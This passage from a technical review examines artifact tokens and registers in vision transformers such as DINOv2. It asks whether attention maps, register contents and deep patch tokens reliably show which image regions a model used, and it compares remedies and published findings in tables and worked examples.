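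Artifacts tend to appear in uniform areas, so a spot in the middle of a clear sky may be affected much more often than other spots. If it were affected 20% of the time, an unwanted part of length 2 would remain, and the student would learn to reproduce it. Uniform areas are therefore the first place to check in the repaired model.

### Training with registers

Darcet and colleagues add registers before training starts, so the network learns to use them as it trains. In their experiments with DINOv2-L, one register was enough to remove the visible artifacts. Segmentation and depth estimation seemed to have an optimal number of registers, while ImageNet accuracy kept improving as they added more. They chose four, which increases computation by less than 2%.

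The high norms moved entirely into the registers. A probe that names the type of aircraft from a single token was right 73.3% of the time on a high-norm patch token in the model without registers, and 71.1% of the time on the register in a model with one register. Registers clean up a small number of patches and leave the rest about as informative as before. Position accuracy on those other patches was 66.3% without registers and 65.8% with four, and pixel reconstruction error was 15.9 without registers and 16.0 with four.

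Training a large model from scratch is too expensive for most people, so in practice this remedy means downloading a model that already has registers, such as DINOv3 or the later DINOv2 versions. That is the obvious choice for a new project, but it doesn't help explain an existing system built on a model without registers, because the downloaded model has different weights and may have learned different features.

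Registers also move attention sinks without removing them. Fesser and colleagues found that in DINOv2-g with registers, the registers took over most of the attention that had gone to patch and [CLS] sinks. Most of these register sinks cancelled a head's update, and a smaller group broadcast a shared vector.

#### Changing the attention layers

Fesser and colleagues tested two changes that give the network other ways to do these jobs. The first, gating, multiplies the attention output by learned factors, so the network can reduce an update to zero without a sink. The second, a global pathway, computes a weighted average of all the tokens and adds it back to each of them. The average is not in the sequence, so tokens cannot attend to it. A training penalty discourages the attention layers from carrying the same shared update.

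They trained Large-size models for 50 epochs with LeJEPA, a self-supervised method, and measured segmentation with linear probes:

| Version | Cancelling sinks per image | Broadcasting sinks per image | mIoU on ADE20K | mIoU on VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 21.2% | 60.1% |
| Gating | 0.00 | 3.80 | 21.6% | 59.5% |
| Global pathway with penalty | – | 0.04 | 18.1% | 52.7% |
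| Both | 0.03 | 0.53 | 21.7% | 61.0% |

Gating removed one kind of sink and greatly increased the other. The version with the fewest broadcasting sinks had the worst segmentation scores, so sink count is a poor measure of model quality. Using both changes gave the best scores, but they beat the standard version by less than one point on each dataset. For now, this work can guide people who design models, but it doesn't help someone fix an existing map.

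### Why object discovery gains more than linear probes

How much registers help depends heavily on the measure. The first three rows below come from Darcet and colleagues, who trained each model with and without registers. The last three come from Jiang and colleagues, who used public models. LOST scores are the percentage of VOC 2007 images with a correctly located object, and the other columns show linear-probe results.

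| Model and remedy | LOST | ADE20K, mIoU | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III, trained registers | 11.7 → 27.1 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 84.7 → 84.7 |
| OpenCLIP, trained registers | 38.8 → 37.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 78.2 → 78.1 |
| DINOv2, trained registers | 35.3 → 55.4 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 84.3 → 84.8 |
| DINOv2, trained registers (public model) | 32.2 → 56.2 | 48.2 → 49.1 | 86.3 → 86.7 |
| DINOv2, test-time register | 32.2 → 53.8 | 48.2 → 49.1 | 86.3 → 86.3 |
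| OpenCLIP, test-time register | 30.8 → 30.9 | 40.2 → 40.3 | 77.4 → 77.5 |

For DINOv2, a test-time register improves object discovery on LOST by more than 20 points, nearly as much as trained registers do. On ADE20K, both give the same improvement of only about one point.

Much of the difference comes from how LOST works. It connects every pair of patches with positive similarity, then starts from the patch with the fewest connections, on the assumption that an object covers less of the image than the background does. From there it collects similar patches and draws a box around them. An artifact token points in a different direction from the ordinary tokens around it, so it may well have the fewest connections. A single artifact token out of 256 can therefore make LOST start in the background, such as the sky or a wall, and the whole image then counts as a failure.

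A segmentation probe labels each patch from its own token, so an artifact token can affect only its own patch's label. If 2.37% of the tokens are artifacts, as in DINOv2-g, repairing all of them can raise the share of correctly labelled patches by at most 2.37 points. The gain will be smaller than that, because the probe already labels some of those patches correctly. Registers hardly change the tokens of the other patches, so those patches add little to the gain. mIoU averages over classes, so this limit doesn't apply to it exactly, but a large gain would still be surprising.

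An ImageNet probe depends even less on the artifacts, because it can rely mostly on the [CLS] token. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that DINOv2 models with registers scored higher on ImageNet than those without, by 0.50 points for Small, 0.38 for Base, 0.68 for Large and 0.39 for giant. Small and Base have no distinct group of high-norm tokens, yet they gain about as much as giant, so removing artifacts is probably not the main reason for the improvement.

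*Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* reports that an image generator built on the Base size of DINOv2 improved from 4.16 to 3.95 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, when it used the version with registers. The paper attributes the improvement to the reduction in high-norm tokens, but here too the two versions of DINOv2 come from separate training runs and may differ in other ways.

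OpenCLIP gains nothing on LOST because Darcet and colleagues ran the method on its attention values, where the artifacts were already absent. With trained registers, its score fell on all three datasets tested, by 3.1 points on COCO. The models with and without registers were again trained separately, so the registers may not have caused the drop. The test-time register gives a cleaner comparison because it edits a single model without changing its weights. With it, the score barely changed.

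The LOST results are more relevant to patch maps. LOST relies on the most extreme patches, and people reading a map are drawn to them too, so a few bad tokens can mislead a reader even when they barely affect a linear probe.

### Choosing a remedy

If the map is meant to explain a particular trained model, the remedy should change that model as little as possible, which favours grey patches or a test-time register. If any good model will do, it is easier to start with one that has registers.

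After any remedy that changes the tokens, one should recompute the norm histograms for every layer and the average over images, which reveals fixed position patterns. It also helps to compare the maps before and after on images with small objects, because a method that smooths away artifacts can also smooth away real detail. The table gives a more specific check for each remedy.

| Remedy | Best suited to | Needs | Main risk | Check afterwards |
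|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey or filled-in patches | A figure | A list of flagged patches | Hiding a small object | Compare the flagged patches with the photograph |
| Test-time register | Explaining an existing model with high-norm tokens | Access to activations, sample images | Missing some of the neurons | Repeat the model's original task and confirm that accuracy has not fallen |
| SINDER | Repairing DINOv2 for repeated use | Fine-tuning | Old classifiers and SAEs may no longer fit | Measure the SAE's reconstruction error on the new tokens |
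| Denoising Vision Transformers | Fixed position patterns | Many crops, or a trained denoising block | Losing useful position information | Run a position probe before and after |
| PH-Reg | Repairing a model for repeated use | Some training on unlabelled images | Copying artifacts that survive the averaging | Inspect large uniform areas |
| Trained registers | A new project | A model released with registers, or full training | Explaining a different model from the one in use | Plot attention for each head, since high-attention patches may remain |

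## Whether attention maps from models with registers show what the output used

Registers remove the bright spots from an attention map, and what remains often looks convincing, such as a bright dog on a dark lawn. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) tested whether these maps show which patches DINOv2 used for its summary of the image. The maps were a good guide in the two smaller sizes of the model but not in the larger ones.

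### The assumption behind the map

In the last layer, each head updates the [CLS] token with a weighted average of value vectors. If all those vectors came from patches, the attention weights would show how much each patch contributed, apart from differences in vector length. Lappe and Giese use the term "patch integration assumption" for the idea that the image summary is a weighted average of patch features and that the attention map shows the weights.

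Registers break the average into two parts:

$$o_{\text{CLS}} = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i}_{\text{patch part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j}_{\text{register part}}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the [CLS] token's attention weight on token $i$, and $v_i$ is that token's value vector. The formula leaves out the [CLS] token's attention to itself. An attention map shows only the weights from the patch part of the formula, because registers have no position on the image grid.

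Suppose an image has two patches, a wheel and some sky, and the model has one register. The [CLS] token's attention weights are 0.08 for the wheel, 0.02 for the sky and 0.90 for the register. If the colour scale runs from the lowest patch weight to the highest, the map shows the wheel at full brightness and the sky as black. The map looks clean, although the two patches together received only a tenth of the attention.

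How much this matters depends on the register's value vector. Suppose the wheel's value vector is (1, 0, 0) and the sky's is (0, 1, 0). The patches' part of the output is then (0.08, 0.02, 0), which has a length of about 0.08.

| Register's value vector | Length of the register part | Cosine similarity between the patch part and the whole update |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| (0, 0, 0.05) | 0.045 | 0.88 |
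| (0.97, 0.24, 0) | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The attention map is identical in all three rows. In the first, the head's update barely depends on the patches on the map. In the second, the register receives 90% of the attention but adds very little, so the patches still determine most of the update. This case is realistic, since Fesser and colleagues found that most register sinks in DINOv2-g have short value vectors. In the third, the register repeats what the patches already supply. Attention weights alone can't distinguish these cases, so a proper test must also compare the outputs.

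### Four sizes of DINOv2

Lappe and Giese first measured attention weights in the published DINOv2 models with registers, which range from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, using photographs from the COCO dataset. For each image, they averaged the [CLS] token's last-layer attention over the heads, then added up the shares for patches and registers separately.

The Small and Base models attended mainly to patches, while Large and giant put more attention on registers. In the giant model, the share of [CLS] attention that went to patches varied widely between images, from most of it to almost none. The split in one image is therefore weak evidence about the split in another.

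*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) reports how much attention the last-layer [CLS] token gives to registers in the smaller models. In DINOv2 with registers, the share was 17.9% in the Small model and 25.6% in Base. In DINOv3, it was 29.1% in Small and 30.6% in Base. If attention were spread evenly, the four registers would get 1.5% in a DINOv2 sequence of 261 tokens and 2.0% in a DINOv3 sequence of 201. Registers therefore get about 12 to 17 times an even share, even in models that attend mostly to patches.

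#### Restricting the last layer

To find out what the registers contributed, Lappe and Giese set the last layer's attention weights on registers to zero, leaving only the contribution from patches. They then set the weights on patches to zero instead, and compared both results with the normal attention output using linear centred kernel alignment (CKA).

CKA measures whether two sets of vectors arrange the same images in the same way. Let $X$ and $Y$ each have one row per image, with the average row already subtracted. The matrix $XX^\top$ then lists the similarity of every pair of images according to $X$, and $YY^\top$ does the same for $Y$. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two lists:

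$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\operatorname{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}.$$

For example, suppose the full output gives one score to each of four photographs: 1 for a dog by day, 1 for a dog by night, −1 for a car by day and −1 for a car by night. These scores separate dogs from cars. An output of 2, 2, −2 and −2 separates them in the same way, and its CKA with the full output is 1. An output of 1, −1, 1 and −1 separates day from night, and its CKA with the full output is 0.

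In the Small and Base models, the patch-only output matched the full output almost perfectly. The match broke down as the models got larger, and in the giant model the register-only output was closer to the full output than the patch-only output was. The pattern was the same for ImageNet photographs.

This CKA result is the strongest evidence in the study because it accounts for the value vectors as well as the attention weights. CKA also subtracts the average across images, so registers that added the same vector to every image could not have produced the result. But CKA gives most weight to the directions along which images differ most, so patches may still supply some of the finer distinctions despite a low score.

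The same problem is visible in the algebra. If $X_p$ holds the patch parts and $X_r$ the register parts, the similarities between images are

$$XX^\top = X_pX_p^\top + X_rX_r^\top + X_pX_r^\top + X_rX_p^\top.$$

An attention map can only help explain $X_p$, and in the large models the first term arranges the images differently from the whole sum.

Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the full output, using one photograph for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They tested it on one new photograph per category, giving it only the patch part or only the register part, and counted an answer as correct if the right category was among its top five predictions. With the patch part alone, it did poorly for the Large and giant models. This is weaker evidence than the CKA result, because a classifier trained on full outputs can fail on altered ones even if the information is still there,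 as may have happened with LoftUp's enlarged tokens.

#### A clean map with a cosine similarity of −0.0092

For one photograph, the giant model with registers produced a clean attention map, visibly tidier than the original DINOv2's, but the map was very misleading. The patch part of the attention output had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 to the full output, so the two were almost at right angles.

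A patch part $p$ that is merely shorter than the register part $r$, and unrelated to it, would still have a positive similarity to the sum. For the similarity to be zero, we need

$$p \cdot (p + r) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad p \cdot r = -\lVert p \rVert^2.$$

Either the patch part was so short that it hardly mattered, or the register part cancelled it along the patch part's direction. The single number is not enough to show which happened, but the map fails as an explanation in both cases. Lappe and Giese note that the gap is not this large for every image, so the photograph is better read as an extreme case than a typical one.

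### The [CLS] token can act as a register

Choosing a model without registers does not avoid the problem. The [CLS] token is in the sequence from the first layer, so it can gather information about the image gradually. The residual connection then carries that information through the last attention block:

$$z'_{\text{CLS}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + a_{\text{CLS}}v_{\text{CLS}} + z_{\text{CLS}},$$

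where $z_{\text{CLS}}$ is the token as it entered the layer. Attention maps leave out this last term completely, and it has no attention weight that one could plot.

Lappe and Giese compared the length of the patch part with that of $z_{\text{CLS}}$ in the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers. Both contributed substantially in the three smaller sizes, but $z_{\text{CLS}}$ dominated in the giant model. They also compared the [CLS] token at each layer with its final state. In the three smaller sizes, the similarity jumped at the last layer, but in the giant model it rose smoothly and was already very high one layer earlier. The giant model's last layer makes only small corrections to the [CLS] token, and its attention map shows where those corrections came from.

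Length alone would be weak evidence, since a long vector might be the same for every image. The researchers therefore repeated the CKA comparison, and the patch part again matched the full output poorly in the larger models. Models with registers also have the residual connection, so a low register share is not enough to justify trusting a map.

A giant model still uses the image. Registers and the [CLS] token start out the same for every image, so anything they contain about a particular image came from its patches in earlier layers, which the last-layer attention map doesn't show.

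For the Small and Base versions of DINOv2, a last-layer map shows reasonably well which patches the last attention layer drew on, though those patch tokens may contain information from elsewhere in the image. Lappe and Giese did not test DINOv3, and its higher register shares at the same model sizes are a reason to check it separately.

### Whether register content depends on the image

Registers can only stand in for patches if they contain information about the image, and earlier studies seemed to disagree about whether they do. Darcet and colleagues' probes could identify a type of aircraft from a single high-norm token. According to Lappe and Giese, *SINDER* instead concluded that these tokens do not depend on the image, because they are almost identical from one image to the next.

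Lappe and Giese found that a register can also be nearly identical from one image to the next. In the second-to-last layer of the giant model, one register always had the highest norm, about ten times that of any other token. Its average cosine similarity between images was 0.9989.

A few huge channels are again the cause. If the register is (60, 2, 0) for one image and (60, 0, 2) for another, their cosine similarity is 3600/3604, or 0.9989.

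The attention block receives the register only after layer normalisation. This divides the whole token by one number, which doesn't change the proportions, but its learned scale can shrink some channels more than others. If it multiplies the first channel by 0.01, the tokens become (0.6, 2, 0) and (0.6, 0, 2), and their similarity falls to 0.08. Lappe and Giese's plots show this kind of shrinkage in the real model. The matrices that compute keys and values can also have near-zero weights for the huge channels. So the near-constant inputs described in the previous section arise only where the learned scale leaves the shared direction large.

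The tokens are nearly constant as vectors, but a probe can still extract information about the image from the channels with smaller values, which resolves most of the dispute.

#### Replacing the registers with those of other images

Registers can contain information that the output doesn't depend on. Parodi and colleagues tested this dependence directly in Small and Base models by replacing the registers after every layer with zeros, the average register at that layer, random noise with matching mean and variance, or the registers of other images. The results below are for the Small models, with ImageNet accuracy and segmentation mIoU from linear probes. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the patch tokens with and without the replacement.

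| Replacement | DINOv2 with registers: ImageNet / VOC | DINOv3: ImageNet / VOC | Patch similarity, DINOv2 / DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 / 71.3 | 62.0 / 78.5 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Zeros | 48.4 / 61.7 | 25.4 / 47.6 | 0.605 / 0.584 |
| Average | 67.0 / 71.6 | 62.1 / 78.6 | 0.959 / 0.999 |
| Noise | 67.0 / 71.5 | 62.0 / 78.6 | 0.955 / 0.998 |
| Other images' registers | 67.8 / 71.2 | 62.0 / 78.6 | 0.952 / 0.998 |

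Replacing registers with zeros greatly reduces accuracy, but a vector of zeros is very different from a normal register, and the disruption spreads through all later layers. Accuracy hardly changes when the replacements are plausible register values. For these tasks, the models need something register-like in those positions, but they don't need image-specific content there. In contrast, replacing the [CLS] token with its average reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance level.

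This agrees with Lappe and Giese, who found that patches dominate the last attention update at these sizes, and with the OpenCLIP experiment in which replacing the high-norm tokens with a constant key and value caused no loss. The informative experiment would be to swap registers between images in the giant model. If Lappe and Giese are right about that model, its ImageNet accuracy should fall sharply, because the [CLS] token would be getting information from the wrong image.

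Individual registers also differ from one another, and in the Small models most of the attention on registers goes to one that predicts the image's category poorly. Parodi reports probes on each register of these models in an earlier blog post on the same project, *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*. In DINOv2, three of the four registers predicted the ImageNet category with 61% to 64% accuracy. The other did much worse, but it received 16.1% of the [CLS] token's attention, out of 17.9% for all four registers. In DINOv3, the register with the most attention (21.1%) had an accuracy of only 3.0%, while another reached 50.1%.

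*Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a similar split in networks that generate images. The registers with the highest norms were the least useful for predicting the category, and those with moderate norms contained more varied information about the image.

#### Colour, lighting and blur

Some of the image-specific content may have little to do with categories. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained probes to predict an image's average colour from DINOv2 tokens. A probe given the average patch token explained 73.5% of the variation, and adding the four registers raised this to 82.0%. Registers helped even when the probe had every patch token separately, raising the figure from 57.3% to 66.3%. The patch tokens may well contain the same information, but registers make it easier for a simple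 probe to use.

The researchers then trained a network to rebuild images from patch tokens and registers. When they kept an image's patch tokens but swapped in the registers from a recoloured copy, the rebuilt image's colours shifted towards the copy's. A network given only the registers recovered some colour and texture but lost most of the objects.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, using a sparse autoencoder trained on all tokens of the Base DINOv2 with registers. The autoencoder's 32,000 features explained more than 88% of the variation, and some of the register-specific features responded to illumination or motion blur. Both studies show that registers contain image-specific information, but neither tests how much of it the [CLS] token uses.

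### A sparse-autoencoder study of registers and outliers

Varma and colleagues go further in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, concluding that the model relies heavily on registers, which hold high-level concepts, and very little on high-norm patch tokens, which act as a "texture sink" for background structure.

They trained separate SAEs on registers and on high-norm tokens from layer 8 of the Small DINOv2 models. For each image, they set the five most active features to zero, decoded the result and measured how much the cosine similarity of the representation fell. They repeated this with the five least active features.

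| SAE trained on | Drop, five most active | Drop, five least active |
|---|---|---|
| Registers only | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| High-norm patch tokens only | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

Removing the weakest register features caused almost as large a drop as removing the strongest ones, so the drop has little to do with which features were removed. The 48.17% figure is therefore weak evidence that the strongest features are important.

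The design of the SAE may explain this. The study's equations describe a standard SAE with a penalty on the sum of the activations, but the notes to its training charts specify exactly six active features per token. If the five weakest features were chosen from those six, the two tests removed at least four of the same features. If they were chosen from the whole dictionary, removing them did nothing because they were already zero. In that case, the 47.05% comes entirely from replacing the registers with the SAE's reconstructions.

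Those reconstructions are already at an angle of roughly 51 degrees to the original tokens before any feature is removed. The comparison doesn't include a run that reconstructs the registers without removing anything, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from reconstruction alone.

Varma and colleagues also doubt that the meaning of the removed features explains the drop. They replaced registers with averages one at a time. The drop was negligible (about 0.01) after the first replacement but reached about 0.50 after the second. From then on, the same five features were the most active whatever the image showed. They call this set the Global Register Signature, and propose that the model can work without one register but not without two.

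If Varma and colleagues replaced the registers in order, the sudden drop may simply come from replacing the second register, rather than from the number replaced. Parodi's blog post identifies the second register as the unusual one that receives most of the attention. Setting it alone to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.9 points, while doing the same to any other register lowered it by less than 0.2. Changing the order of replacement would show whether this explanation is right. It would still leave a conflict, because Parodi and colleagues replaced all four registers with averages in the same model and the patch tokens kept a similarity of 0.959. The two studies may have computed the averages differently.

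The results for high-norm tokens have a more basic problem, because earlier studies found no outliers in the Small DINOv2. Varma and colleagues selected the top 2.37% of tokens by norm, a share taken from DINOv2-g, so their selection has the problem with percentiles described earlier. Unless the model has a separate group of high-norm tokens at layer 8 that disappears by the output, the "outliers" are ordinary patch tokens with slightly larger norms, which would explain why altering them has little effect. When Parodi and colleagues set four random patch tokens to zero in Small models, accuracy fell by no more than about one point.

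The labels may also be unreliable. The researchers named the features by having Gemma 3, a vision-language model, describe the patches where each was most active. These captions describe the pixels in a patch, but an artifact token may not describe the pixels in its own patch. Parodi also reports that at layer 8 of the Small DINOv2 with registers, probes on any token identified the ImageNet category less than 6% of the time, which doesn't fit well with the idea that registers are full of high-level concepts at that depth.

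A narrower finding about positions still holds. Badly reconstructed registers disrupt the whole representation, whereas badly reconstructed patch tokens hardly affect it, although the two SAEs are about equally inaccurate. This is consistent with the damage caused by zeros in the other study. It doesn't establish what registers contain, and it provides no evidence about true high-norm tokens, which would require repeating the work on a model that has them. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only one layer of one model size, and they have already trained SAEs for Base and Large.

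### Whether to build models without registers

Lappe and Giese argue that interpretable models should have no registers, and no [CLS] token in the hidden layers either. The network would then have to form its summary from the patches at the end, as the patch integration assumption requires. To stop the network from storing global information in patch tokens again, they favour training penalties on those tokens, such as the one in SINDER.

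The proposal addresses the real cause, but nobody has shown that it works at scale. Lappe and Giese acknowledge that finding out whether it would hurt performance requires comparing matched models.

Besides the gains described in the previous section, registers seem to make patch tokens less dependent on the [CLS] token. When Parodi and colleagues set that token to zero, the segmentation score of the Small DINOv2 fell by 37.1 points without registers and by only 0.7 with them. The researchers argue that zeros exaggerate such effects, but the contrast is large.

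Registers are currently worth keeping for anyone whose maps come from patch tokens, such as similarity or SAE maps. Their drawback affects [CLS] attention maps, and one can stop treating those as explanations where they fail the checks below.

Two other designs are less drastic. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, point out that standard models process the [CLS] token and patch tokens identically despite their different roles. Their remedy, as Parodi and colleagues describe it, is specialised normalisation for the two. Shi and colleagues instead select which patch features go into the [CLS] token. Either design might bring the [CLS] summary closer to the patches, but confirming this would need the same restriction test.

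### Measuring the register share

Before showing a [CLS] attention map from a model with registers, one should measure how much of the attention the map leaves out. The register share for a layer is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j}{\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j},$$

with the weights averaged over heads if the map averages them. It is worth computing $R$ for the image in the figure and for a few hundred others, because the giant model varies so much between images. The caption can then say, for example, "registers received 70% of the attention, which this map does not show".

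No study has established how much attention a map can safely leave out. As a rough guide, the share left out is about 18% in the Small DINOv2 model and 26% in the Base model, and in both the patch-only output still matches the full one. If the share is above one half, the map leaves out most of the attention it is supposed to explain.

A high share can be a false alarm if the registers have short value vectors, so the next step is to multiply each weight by the length of its value vector and recompute the share. In the two-patch example, $R$ is 90% in both of the first two rows of the table, but the corrected share is 90% in the first and 31% in the second, where the register adds little.

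The corrected share still ignores direction. A fuller check has three steps:

1. Compute the last layer's attention output for the [CLS] token as usual, and again with the weights on registers set to zero.
2. Compare the two outputs, using cosine similarity for a single image or CKA for a collection.
3. Compare the length of the patch part with that of the [CLS] token as it entered the layer, which also matters in models without registers.

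One ordinary run of the model produces all the vectors needed. The comparison has to use them after the layer's output matrix has been applied to the heads' outputs. In DINOv2, the patch part also has to include the learned scaling that the model applies before adding the update to the residual stream.

If the patch part matches the full output poorly, or is much shorter than the incoming [CLS] token, the map can still show where the last layer attended, but explaining the output requires an attribution method that follows the influence of patches through all the layers.

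## Whether deep patch tokens still represent their own part of the image

Every patch map except a [CLS] attention map assumes that a token deep in the network still carries information about the patch where it started. Attention gives some reason to doubt this, because it adds information from other patches at every layer, but the residual connection keeps what was already in the token. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have used "local" to mean several different things.

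### How much of a token survives the mixing

Suppose each layer keeps 90% of a token and fills the remaining 10% with the average of all the patch tokens in the image. The average itself then stays the same from layer to layer, and after $L$ layers the token for patch $i$ is

$$z_i^L = 0.9^L\, x_i + (1 - 0.9^L)\, \bar x,$$

where $x_i$ is the token at the start and $\bar x$ is the average. After 12 layers, the depth of a Base model, about 28% of the token is its own. After 24 layers, the depth of a Large model, only 8% is.

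It would be easy to conclude that deep tokens are nearly useless for maps. But subtracting the average from every token gives

$$z_i^L - \bar x = 0.9^L\,(x_i - \bar x).$$

The differences between tokens have all shrunk by the same factor, so a PCA map would look the same at layer 24 as at the start.

A similarity map would look very different. Suppose half the patches show a wheel and their tokens start as (1, 0), while the other half show sky and their tokens start as (0, 1). The cosine similarity between a wheel token and a sky token is then 0. After 24 layers, the tokens are about (0.54, 0.46) and (0.46, 0.54), and their similarity is 0.99.

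Real networks also differ from this model. Attention adds an update to the residual stream without scaling down what is there, so the patch embedding remains in the sum in full, although later updates may be much longer than the embedding or may cancel it. A short component can still be easy to read if nothing else in the token points the same way. The MLP can also re-encode a patch's content along new directions, so a token can look nothing like the original embedding and still depend entirely on its own patch.

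Where the added content comes from matters too. A map of wheels will still make sense if a token on a wheel collects information from the rest of the wheel, but not if a token on the sky collects that information. Telling these cases apart takes measurements on real models, because the percentages don't show where the content came from.

### Four meanings of "local"

| Property | How to measure it | What a high score can hide |
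|---|---|---|
| Decodable position | Train a linear classifier to predict the token's place in the grid | The token may contain nothing about what the patch shows |
| Decodable appearance | Train a linear decoder to predict the patch's colours, edges and textures | The information may come from similar patches nearby |
| Matching across crops | Find the most similar token in another crop of the same image | The match may be to the right region but the wrong spot |
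| Dependence on the token's own patch | Change the pixels of one patch at a time and see how far the token moves | The change may not affect the feature on the map |

Of the four kinds of evidence, position is the weakest for showing that the tokens form a map of image content. In a model that adds position embeddings at the start, a token can still encode its grid position even if its patch is hidden. Position probes are more useful for showing what a high-norm token has lost, as described earlier.

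#### Appearance and matching

Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, measured the second and third properties without any human labels. For appearance, they described each patch by 122 numbers in six groups: average colour, a histogram of colour values, edge directions, how quickly the brightness varies, fine texture, and the main components of the raw pixels. They trained a linear decoder on the tokens of 10,000 ImageNet images and tested it on another 10,000. The score for each number $y$ is

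$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (\hat y_j - y_j)^2}{\sum_j (y_j - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\hat y_j$ is the prediction for patch $j$. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A low score doesn't prove that the information is gone, since a nonlinear decoder might still find it.

A high score doesn't prove that the information came from the patch, either. A blue patch of sky usually has blue neighbours, so a token could support a good guess at its patch's colour without containing anything from that patch. One control is to train the same decoder to predict the patch's colour from a neighbouring token. If the patch's own token gives an $R^2$ of 0.6 and the neighbour's gives 0.5, most of the score requires no information from the patch.

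For matching, the researchers cut out about a tenth of a photograph, enlarged the cutting to the normal input size, and ran it and the whole photograph through the model separately. Each token $i$ from the crop was paired with the most similar token from the whole image:

$$m(i) = \arg\max_j \cos\left(z_i^{\text{crop}},\, z_j^{\text{full}}\right).$$

A match counts as correct if it lands anywhere inside the area the crop came from, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The test used 628 crops from 157 photographs.

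The crop removes most of the surrounding scene and changes the scale. If a token absorbs a lot from its surroundings, the crop's token may not resemble the token for the same place in the full image. Matching therefore tests for the influence of context, which appearance decoding misses. A token whose length comes mostly from context might be hard to match even if it supports perfect colour predictions.

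#### Dependence on the patch itself

A direct test of dependence replaces one patch at a time. If $x^{(j)}$ is the image with patch $j$ replaced, for instance by a blurred version, one can compute the share of token $i$'s sensitivity that belongs to its own patch:

$$S_i = \frac{\lVert z_i(x) - z_i(x^{(i)}) \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert z_i(x) - z_i(x^{(j)}) \rVert}.$$

Suppose replacing a token's own patch moves the token by 3, and replacing any one of the other 255 patches moves it by 0.02. The own patch's share of the total is 3/(3 + 255 × 0.02), or 37%. It has by far the largest influence of any single patch, but the other patches combined have more. Whether the token counts as local depends on what the map is for.

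This share describes the whole token, and a single feature can behave differently from the rest. For example, Han and colleagues' "roaring face" feature depends on patches other than the one where it is most active. The other three measurements cannot replace this test because they measure what a token contains, not where that content came from.

### Evidence that tokens stay local

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, studied individual hidden units in the MLPs of ViT-B/16, a Base-size classifier with 12 layers. For each unit, they generated an image that activated it strongly, found the ImageNet photographs that activated it most, and mapped its activation across the patches of those photographs.

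The image generated for one unit in layer 5 looked like gravel. The photograph that activated the unit most showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the unit was active on almost all the gravel but not on the lizard. Maps for units in deeper layers also roughly outlined one kind of content. This surprised the researchers, because attention lets any patch influence any other from the first layer on.

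In the last layer, however, a unit that responded most to shopping carts was about equally active across the whole picture. To test whether this layer spreads information about the image to every patch, Ghiasi and colleagues applied the classifier normally used on the final [CLS] token to individual patch tokens, without retraining it. It was right 75.75% of the time on average and 80.16% at the best position in the grid, compared with 84.20% for [CLS].

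They also kept the [CLS] token out of the first 11 layers, then inserted the same fixed vector for every image before the last layer. The model still classified 78.61% of images correctly, so a single layer can gather most of the information needed to summarize the image. This fits Lappe and Giese's finding that the [CLS] token changes sharply at the last layer in all but the largest DINOv2 model.

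The way such models are trained suggests why their patch tokens change too. When the loss uses only the final [CLS] token, neither the patch tokens output by the last layer nor their queries in that layer affect the loss. But the patches share the query matrix with [CLS], so they may well collect much the same average of the image, and nothing in training discourages this.

The gravel map is good evidence that the unit separates gravel from lizard, but weaker evidence that each token uses its own pixels, because most gravel patches are surrounded by other gravel patches. The maps are also examples chosen from the images that activate each unit most.

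Ghiasi and colleagues show that nearly all of the final patch tokens contain the image's category. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the tokens contain roughly identical information, because each token could also contain details of its own patch. The position probes on DINOv2-g described earlier show that last-layer tokens are not interchangeable in that model.

#### Rebuilding the image from deep tokens

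Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, trained networks to reconstruct the input image from a model's internal activations. They compared ViT-B/16 with DETR, an object detector that puts a transformer on top of a convolutional network.

Images rebuilt from the final layer of ViT-B/16 stayed close to the originals, including fine detail. When the researchers recoloured an object, the rebuilt image had the new colour. Images rebuilt from DETR lost detail with depth, and objects drifted towards typical shapes and colours. By the later stages, these images had a higher pixel error than a plain grey average of the dataset but still contained recognisable objects, so pixel error alone is a poor measure of what a representation contains.

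The result for ViT-B/16 is evidence that its last-layer tokens, taken together, retain spatial information. It doesn't show that each token represents its own patch, because the inverse network has the same structure as the original encoder, including attention, and can rebuild a patch from information in other tokens. If each token held its right-hand neighbour's contents, this network could learn to shift them back and still produce a perfect picture, but every patch map would be off by one column. Testing each token alone requires a decoder without attention, like the linear one that Weng and colleagues used.

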